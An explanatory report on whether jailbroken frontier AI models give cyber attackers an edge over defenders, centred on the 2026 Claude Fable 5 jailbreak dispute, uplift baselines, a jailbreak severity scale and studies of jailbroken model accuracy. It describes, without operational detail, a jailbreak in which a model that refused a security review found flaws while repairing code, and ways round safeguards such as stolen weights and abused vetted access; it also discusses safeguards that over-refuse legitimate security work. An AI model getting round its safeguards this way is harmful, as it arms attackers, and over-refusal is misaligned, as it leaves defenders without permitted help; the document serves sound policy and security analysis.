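# Do jailbroken frontier AI models give attackers cyber capabilities that defenders lack?

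## What a jailbreak is, and what it has to be compared with

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The companies that build these models want the public to use them for programming and research, without giving every user a hacking tool. So they add safeguards, measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block.

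People disagree about how much harm a jailbreak causes. In June 2026, the US government restricted a new model, Claude Fable 5, over a reported jailbreak that its developer, the AI company Anthropic, considered minor. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the severity of that case as contested. Much of the dispute is over whether the alarming things a jailbroken model can do are new to attackers or already possible with a free tool.

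### Attack, defence and the skill they share

An attack on a computer system usually runs in stages. The attacker gathers information about possible targets, picks one, and looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. The attacker then gets in with an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Once inside, the attacker tries to stay there unnoticed and does the intended damage, such as stealing data or destroying systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found extensive research showing that AI can help at several of these stages, and strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups already used it.

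Defenders search their own code for vulnerabilities, write patches (software changes that remove a vulnerability) and install them. They also watch their networks for intruders, shut out any they find and repair what they can. A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Delay can be dangerous because attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying the patch, as Anthropic notes in a July 2026 description of its safeguards.

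Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in the same way, so the search itself doesn't reveal whether the person will fix a flaw, report it or use it to break in. Companies also hire penetration testers to attack their systems and learn what a real intruder could do. Even plainly offensive skills therefore have a large legitimate use, and the field calls such skills dual use. According to Anthropic, legitimate and criminal uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model often receives little more than the text of the request, and a criminal can type the same words as a hospital's security team.

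A rule of refusing every security question would be simple but bad, because defenders need help with these tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders.

### Where developers draw the line

Developers combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. They also set rules on who may use which version, and monitor accounts over time for patterns that no single request would show. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI developers, points out that safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak that gets past the refusals can therefore be useful to an attacker.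 Methods for removing the capability itself are still largely experimental.

In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, as it explained at the launch. Fable 5 went to the general public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Limiting a release to a selected group in this way is called vetted access. When Fable 5's safeguards catch a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, dated September, describes the same pairing.

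The July description sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as making ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion. Anthropic intends the classifiers to block all of it. High-risk dual use covers the dangerous parts of security professionals' ordinary work, such as penetration testing. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. Low-risk dual use mostly helps defenders, and a typical example is finding a vulnerability that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. Benign use covers work such as debugging that has almost no potential for abuse, so blocking it is probably an error.

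Vulnerability finding appears in two of these categories. A request counts as low-risk if widely available models from other companies can find the flaw, and as high-risk if they can't. A request that Anthropic blocks this month could therefore be acceptable under its own rules next month if a rival releases a better model.

OpenAI restricts its model GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack on a given vulnerability works. OpenAI gives fuller access to a small group of testers first. It also trained Astra so that the company can make the public version's refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

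Classifiers block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through, and a developer can choose which error to make more often. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the "safety margin", so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also hinders more honest programmers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for this model is much larger than in any earlier launch. At release, the safeguards on all topics together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate is presumably a good deal higher for security teams, because their everyday work closely resembles what the classifiers are meant to block.

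### How much a jailbreak unblocks

The safety margin complicates the word "jailbreak". Someone who gets a request past the classifiers has jailbroken the model even if the request was harmless and Anthropic blocked it only out of caution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches something that the safeguards really exist to stop, but only one specific thing. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. (CNAS uses "universal" for added text that works across many different requests, sometimes in unrelated fields such as hacking and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks the narrower meaning is enough.)

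Breadth matters because attacks have stages. A narrow jailbreak helps with one stage and leaves the attacker to find help elsewhere for the rest, while a universal one may cover every stage. CNAS adds depth as a separate measure, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. A jailbreak that stops working after one reply is of limited use to somebody who wants the model to run an intrusion.

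Testers still find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended models, but the effort required varies widely. CNAS recounts that in January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak being found. Three months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results don't show a trend, because the models and defences were different. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

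The danger of a jailbreak also depends on how capable the model is, because even a universal jailbreak of a mediocre model gives the attacker only mediocre help.

### Four ways to get a capable model

An attacker who wants a capable model can jailbreak one that has safeguards. This takes effort, and it happens on the developer's computers, where the developer can notice the jailbreak, close the account and train a new classifier to detect the technique.

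Anyone can avoid all that by downloading an open-weight model's parameters, running the model privately and stripping it of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that this lets attackers move their use of AI entirely offline, outside any oversight. But attackers get only the models that developers have chosen to publish, which may be less capable than the strongest guarded models.

Attackers can also steal or buy access. A stolen customer account normally keeps the safeguards that applied to the customer, but stolen model parameters come with no classifier or monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires.

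Finally, an attacker can misuse vetted access, either by posing as a defender or by being a defender who has changed sides. The Frontier Model Forum lists the weaknesses of vetting: people can fabricate credentials, affiliations change, legitimate organisations have malicious insiders, and checking applicants by hand does not scale. An attacker who gets access this way does not need a jailbreak for any task the programme permits.

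These routes are substitutes for one another. Closing off a jailbreak stops an attacker only if the remaining routes lead to something worse.

### The two comparisons

The baseline is what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, using the best tools and models otherwise available. It includes whichever of the other three routes are open to that attacker, along with ordinary security software such as vulnerability scanners. Uplift is how much more the attacker achieves with the jailbroken model than at the baseline. The guarded product itself provides part of the baseline. CyberScoop, a security news site, observed at the launch of Fable 5 that a user who gets all cyber answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, still has "impressive – though not unique" dual-use help.

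Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how much uplift depends on the baseline. Log4Shell is a severe vulnerability in a widely used piece of logging software, and it became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month would have provided a large uplift, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. The same model finding it today would provide no uplift, because every scanner detects it. On the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic drafted in July 2026, uplift is called "capability gain", and scoring stops if it is zero.

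People who agree on this definition can still measure against different baselines. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic described uplift as help that attackers could not have got from other sources, and gave internet search engines as the example. By the end of that month, it was also counting weaker AI models as existing tools. That baseline is much harder to beat, so the same jailbreak will look less serious against it. The choice of baseline also matters in uplift studies, where researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. If the people without the model have only internet access, the result does not show how much a jailbroken frontier model adds to an open-weight one.

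The baseline also depends on the attacker. Help that makes a novice a passable intruder may add nothing for an expert who could already do the same work. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' risk thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally say little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, although those groups may be able to do the most damage. It also found no agreed definition of "significant" uplift. Uplift does not have to mean a new ability. According to SecurityBrief UK, a trade publication, Anthropic's framework also counts a jailbreak that materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires.

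"Capabilities that defenders lack" requires a second comparison, with what defenders can do rather than with the baseline. Let *J* be the set of things an attacker can do with the jailbroken model, *B* the set the attacker can do at the baseline, and *D* the set defenders can do with the models and tools they hold. (Doing a task at a tenth of the cost counts as a different thing.) Uplift is the part of *J* outside *B*, and what defenders lack is the part of *J* outside *D*. A jailbreak gives attackers something both new to them and unavailable to defenders only where *J* contains things in neither *B* nor *D*. The hypothetical cases below show that either condition can hold without the other.

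| | Defenders have the capability | Defenders lack the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **The jailbreak adds to the attacker's baseline** | A jailbroken Fable 5 finds a flaw that no other model open to the attacker can find. The software's maintainers have Mythos 5 and can search for the same flaw. | A jailbroken Fable 5 finds the same flaw, but the maintainers have no vetted access and their own tools miss it. |
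| **The jailbreak adds nothing to the baseline** | A jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. Every scanner detects it. | The attacker's open-weight model can already write the exploit. A small hospital has neither the staff nor the computing power to test its own systems in the same way. |

When the maintainers have Mythos 5, the jailbreak gives the attacker real uplift but no advantage in skill over them, because both sides are using the same underlying model. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first and how fast users install the patch. The hospital is in a worse position, even though the jailbreak has changed nothing for it. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would not help the hospital, and a wider safety margin could hurt it by blocking its own requests.

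*D* also varies between defenders. The Frontier Model Forum warns that advanced defensive AI may reach only well-resourced organisations, and Bengio and colleagues add that critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, a constraint attackers do not share. A jailbreak can simultaneously leave a large bank level with its attackers and a volunteer programmer far behind them.

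The comparison also depends on lead time, the period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Giving defenders a less guarded model than the public gets is an attempt to create lead time. Meta's risk framework, as the Frontier Model Forum summarises it, sets a threshold for the opposite situation, in which a model automatically finds and exploits critical, previously unknown vulnerabilities "before defenders can find and patch them". A universal jailbreak cuts lead time short on the day attackers learn of it. Better open-weight models will end it anyway once they reach the same level, so any particular jailbreak provides uplift only until the baseline catches up.

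A developer can extend defenders' lead time by delaying a model's public release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic did this on 30 November 2026, when it paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The value of the extra weeks depends on how many flaws defenders find and patch, and how many of those patches are installed, before attackers get an equally capable model.

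## The Fable 5 case of June 2026

The choice of baseline began to matter in practice three days after Fable 5 came out. Researchers at Amazon had got past some of the model's safeguards. The US government treated this as a threat to national security, and Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same things. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government then used export controls to halt the model, the first time it had done so with a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

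### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily show new frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government its release date several times and that nobody objected.

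The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a narrower jailbreak. Axios counted calls from at least five other companies by Friday morning. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic's side remembers a call at 1 p.m. on Friday that set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

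It took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. US rules also treat access by a non-citizen inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

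The order also covered Mythos 5, the less guarded model used by vetted defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They lost access to it because of a jailbreak of Fable 5.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

Amazon has not published its report. The fullest account comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic showed her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the site of her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but found the same flaws while repairing it. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also produced code that demonstrated how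 to exploit a vulnerability.

The choice of test material limits what the results can show. A model may recognise a publicly known flaw from its training data instead of searching for it. A planted flaw does test searching, but the researchers set the difficulty. Results on either kind are weak evidence of whether a model can find unknown flaws in important software, which was the main worry about Mythos. The report could show that some of the model's underlying capability got past the safeguards, but not how much.

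Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It said in a post on 30 June that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the report. It tested eight models on the single exploit demonstration: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight reproduced it, including Haiku, the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models, so the task was not demanding.

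Kimi is the most informative model on the list because its weights are open and free to download. If it finds the same flaws and writes the same demonstration, Amazon's jailbreak gives an attacker no advantage over using Kimi. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models found these flaws without any bypass, which makes them a fair baseline. If those models had needed jailbreaks too, the comparison would have shown only that several companies had the same problem.

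Anthropic had an obvious interest in the retest's outcome, and it published the result without success rates or the number of attempts. The phrase "could identify" covers both a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries and one that finds it every time, though the first is a much worse tool. The retest also covers only the flaws Amazon happened to use, so it doesn't show what the same approach would have found with Fable 5 on harder code.

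Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, addressed that gap in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that Fable could not find every security bug in the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Amazon did not claim it could. In his account, Fable could write a proof of concept for a vulnerability, but only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. His account fits Moussouris's description, but it is also second-hand, since she wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

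### The government's reasons

Officials based their case mostly on what the underlying model could do, while their critics focused on what the report had shown. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public version of the official case on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him saying that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He argued that if Mythos is a cyberweapon, it is hard to deny that a bypass letting people use it is serious.

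The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had held back the version without strong safeguards because of the cyber risk. If people can easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model might carry a national-security risk large enough to justify government action. An administration official used similar reasoning to explain why the order singled out one company, telling Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not passed the bar set by Mythos.

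This is a reasonable argument if the jailbreak opened up Mythos-level abilities. Fox Business reported that it unlocked the advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic and Moussouris both say it did not, and the government has published no analysis showing otherwise. Officials on Thursday night had a harder problem than their critics had a week later. The model was two days old, several companies were calling, and a jailbreak that unlocks one blocked behaviour can look like a sign that the rest can be unlocked too. A 90-minute deadline was too short to establish whether that was true of this one.

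Officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, according to a report by the news site Semafor that Nolan cites, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Tom's Hardware, also citing Semafor, gives a different version in which the group had gained access to Mythos itself and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The two versions call for different remedies. Better safeguards on Fable would not have stopped the outsiders who, according to Tom's Hardware, used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model in April.

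Sacks also complained about Anthropic's conduct, saying that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official, speaking to Fox Business, accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to the company insisted that it had never refused to fix anything and had received no details. No public record shows which account is correct. Either way, Anthropic's response has no bearing on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

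The government gave its most formal explanation of the order in July, when Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler testified to a House committee. He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. But then the government's case depends on how dangerous the model is when the safeguards fail, and it has not made its assessment of that public.

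In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties had requested the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether the capability of concern was unique to this model or present in others, including open-weight ones, that remained in unrestricted use. Kessler's reported testimony contains no such comparison. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export limits on frontier models may sometimes be warranted, questioned whether objective security concerns were driving this order, in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

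### The case from defence

Moussouris objected to calling the behaviour in Amazon's report a bypass. She thinks the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders is help them repeatedly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. A model can't fix a flaw it hasn't found. She concluded that nobody could meaningfully remove the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

Moussouris thought the Fable order did the same sort of damage as a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on controlling exports of arms and dual-use technology. The change added "intrusion software" to the control list, in wording so broad that it also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks across borders. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them. She also thought the Fable order did nothing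 to slow attackers, who could use foreign and open-weight models instead.

Her point about repair is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the ability is useful to defenders, not that it is useless to attackers. Kahn (2026), writing for Fortune, notes that attackers could use the same process to spot vulnerabilities, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. The case against the order also depends on the retest. If Fable 5 had been finding flaws that nothing else could find, its answer to a request for repairs would have been a serious leak, even though honest programmers make the same request every day.

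Many of her colleagues agreed. Stamos organised an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The number of signatories grew while the letter stayed open, from more than 40 on the evening of Sunday 14 June (Axios) to about 100 on Monday (Kahn) and 126 a little later (SC Media). The 126 included at least 26 current and former security chiefs. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could do what Amazon had demonstrated.

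Two critics thought the signatories were being inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some of them had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other, and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos's cyber abilities anyway. The signatories wrote that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". If the models are better than the alternatives, they are presumably better for attackers too; otherwise, defenders could have switched to GPT-5.5 and lost little.

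The letter is most persuasive about Mythos 5 and somewhat overstates the loss of Fable 5. Mythos 5 was clearly valuable to the vetted defenders who had it, and the jailbreak did not affect how they used it. Fable 5 was a strong general programming model, but its safeguards blocked so much security work that, as the signatories recalled, it became a joke among professionals on launch day. Removing it deprived defenders of good programming help, but not much specialised security help.

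The value of a ban also depends on how long the alternatives would stay behind. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open models less than a year. If he was right, even a perfectly enforced ban would have delayed attackers by only months. That delay could still have been useful if defenders had kept Mythos 5 and used the time to fix vulnerabilities, but the order also stopped defenders from using the model.

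Nearly everyone in the dispute had something at stake. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it was an unlikely company to set off a shutdown. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or at the government's request. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and it chose the report's only outside reader, Moussouris. She runs a company that advises on handling vulnerabilities, but she also sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order.

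The public evidence that the jailbreak was narrow comes from Anthropic's tests and a reader Anthropic picked. The public case that it was dangerous relies on statements by officials who showed no evidence. Either side could be right, but the claim that the jailbreak was narrow is better supported because Anthropic named the models it tested. Amazon could let others check the result by giving independent testers the code and the outputs, which would be safe enough if every flaw really is already known or planted.

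### The return, and the new classifier

On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models. The wording suggests that something had changed since 12 June and avoids calling the original order a mistake. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter by Lutnick, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes earlier government access to its models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

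The visible technical change was a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. As a result, Fable 5 now also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the company promised to reduce these errors over time.

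Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour and that any attempt would hurt defence. The first prediction looks too strong, at least for this technique. The second came true, as she pointed out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She added that most organisations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has given a figure for the attempts it blocks but none for the extra harmless requests it refuses, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worth it.

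Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's retest. For flaws as easy as Amazon's, the new classifier may therefore hinder attackers very little, and it may also hinder defenders little as long as Opus answers. Defenders lose more on harder repairs, where Fable is better than Opus, because a blocked defender gets a worse answer while the attacker's other options are unchanged. On the published evidence, the fix did more to end the dispute than to reduce what attackers could do.

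### A scale for the next dispute

In June, there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

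| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools reach the same result | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
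| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort lies between knowing the technique and running an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first two axes describe what the attacker gains from a jailbreak, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Assessors may raise the final level above the sum but never lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the developer can't fix the weakness soon, the jailbreak can be combined with other known ones, or a single output is dangerous enough on its own.

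Anthropic illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell. In the version of the example set in December 2021, capability gain is high because no other tool can find the flaw. If the technique works only for that flaw, breadth is zero. The other two scores depend on how hard the technique is to use and to get. An assessor could still raise the total, even for a narrow technique, because the listed reasons for doing so include a new critical flaw in widely used software.

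In the present-day version, the model gives the same answer, but the baseline has moved, so the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't count. The technique would be rated CJS-0 even if it were widely available online and worked on the first try. That is the right rating for the jailbreak, even though attackers could still use the flaw to rob a company that never installed the patch.

If Anthropic's retest is right, Amazon's jailbreak is also CJS-0 for the same reason, even though Anthropic's officials called it relatively simple and Moussouris's post soon made it public. If Sacks is right that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. With the scale, both sides would have seen in June that they were arguing about capability gain, though this would not have ended the argument. Tests of other models can help to settle that question.

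### Who sets the baseline

Those tests require someone to decide what counts as an existing tool. In Anthropic's July draft, the baseline "might include" vulnerability scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until it fails), public exploit frameworks and comparable public resources. Assessors will find more uplift if they leave out the best open-weight model, and less if they include a tool that only a few specialists can operate.

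At present, developers usually grade the jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both work on AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several large developers. They report that the grading rubrics are often secret and differ between companies, and that developers have a reason to grade low because a severe jailbreak is embarrassing. They welcome the CJS scale as the start of a shared standard. They also want developers to publish their rubrics and let people who find jailbreaks appeal to an independent expert. Eventually, they want an outside body to do the grading.

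An independent grader would fix the conflict of interest but would still be measuring against a moving baseline. If three companies take turns releasing models, each slightly better than the last, a jailbreak of any one of them adds only a little to what attackers can already do with the other two, so every jailbreak gets a low score. After a year, attackers can do far more than before, though no assessor has recorded a serious jailbreak. Using a fixed date as the baseline would reveal the growth, but it would also penalize a new model for abilities that anyone can download. The moving baseline is suitable for deciding whether to withdraw a particular product, but not for judging whether attackers are gaining on defenders over time.

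Anthropic's draft refers only to the tools available at the time of assessment. A developer that takes three months to grade a report therefore compares the jailbreak with tools that have improved in the meantime, and may give it a lower score. The fair comparison is with the tools available when an attacker could first have used the jailbreak.

### Experts, novices and the zero rule

The capability-gain axis gives more weight to jailbreaks that help experts. Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a jailbreak unblocks something useful to experts "and not only novices", and the top score requires expert-level output or a significant acceleration of experts' work. This weighting makes sense because experts can do the most harm, and help that impresses a beginner is often available in a textbook.

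A jailbreak can still score highly when a novice uses it, because the score depends on the quality of the output. An expert-level exploit is just as good whoever asked for it. The draft also lowers the score when a technique produces many wrong answers that only an expert could spot. That is right for novices too, because they couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

The scale may miss jailbreaks that give attackers a moderate amount of help. For example, a professional might be able to finish a task in a day with free tools, while a beginner can't do it at all. If a jailbroken model does the task for the beginner in ten minutes, an assessor could still score the capability gain at zero, because existing tools reach the same result. Scoring would then stop before the axis for ease of weaponisation. That axis might have captured part of the change, since it gives higher scores to jailbreaks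 in which the model does more of the work, but it mainly concerns skill with language models, not skill at hacking. No axis measures how many more people can now carry out an attack.

How serious this is depends on how assessors read the rule. The trade press describes the framework as counting a material reduction in expertise, time or resources as a gain. On that reading, the beginner's jailbreak would score above zero. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by scoring the gain separately for a novice and for an expert and using the higher score.

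The distinction probably matters little for the Amazon jailbreak, because a beginner could have put the same code into Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, which need no more skill to use than Fable.

### Reports since the return

On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that expert testers were still trying. It also opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as unusually open because anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models are affected.

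Their article, published on 3 August, cites only the "alleged narrow" jailbreak from June for Fable 5. Their latest example of a universal jailbreak that produced help with cyberattacks is from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had good reason to mention a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 if they knew of one, so the omission is evidence that nobody had found one by then. The evidence is weak, since a finder may keep quiet while Anthropic prepares a fix.

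Claims of further Fable 5 jailbreaks in July 2026 should count as unconfirmed. That month, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC for independent handling. CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. A reported jailbreak still needs to be reproduced before it is confirmed, and its severity would still depend on what other models can do.

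## Experiments on jailbroken models and on people using AI

A model may give worse answers when jailbroken than it gives to legitimate questions, and even a good answer doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to use it. Some experiments have measured how much ability a model keeps once it is jailbroken. Others have given AI to one group of people but not to another, and compared how well the two groups break into practice systems.

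### What a jailbreak costs the model

It is hard to grade the answers of a jailbroken model. Only an expert on bombs can tell whether the model has given good instructions for making one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. What they called the jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

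jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in accuracy, so a model that normally gets 80% of the questions right, but 60% when jailbroken, has a tax of 25%. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model agreed to answer, so refusals don't lower it.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on versions of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old models. The jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of the models' answers by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Two jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could produce answers of very different quality.

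*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a similar experiment by Anthropic researchers on much stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They tested each jailbreak on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. A real attacker would keep rewording a request until it worked well, so the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak.

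On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. These losses are relative, like the tax in the formula. In percentage points, they averaged 20.4 for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Haiku's loss | Opus 4.6, normal → jailbroken | Opus's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 25.5 points (39%) | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.1 points (6%) |
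| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 27.1 points (33%) | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.1 points (2%) |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 15.2 points (32%) | 71.9% → 67.4% | 4.5 points (6%) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 16.2 points (30%) | 66.7% → 66.7% | none |
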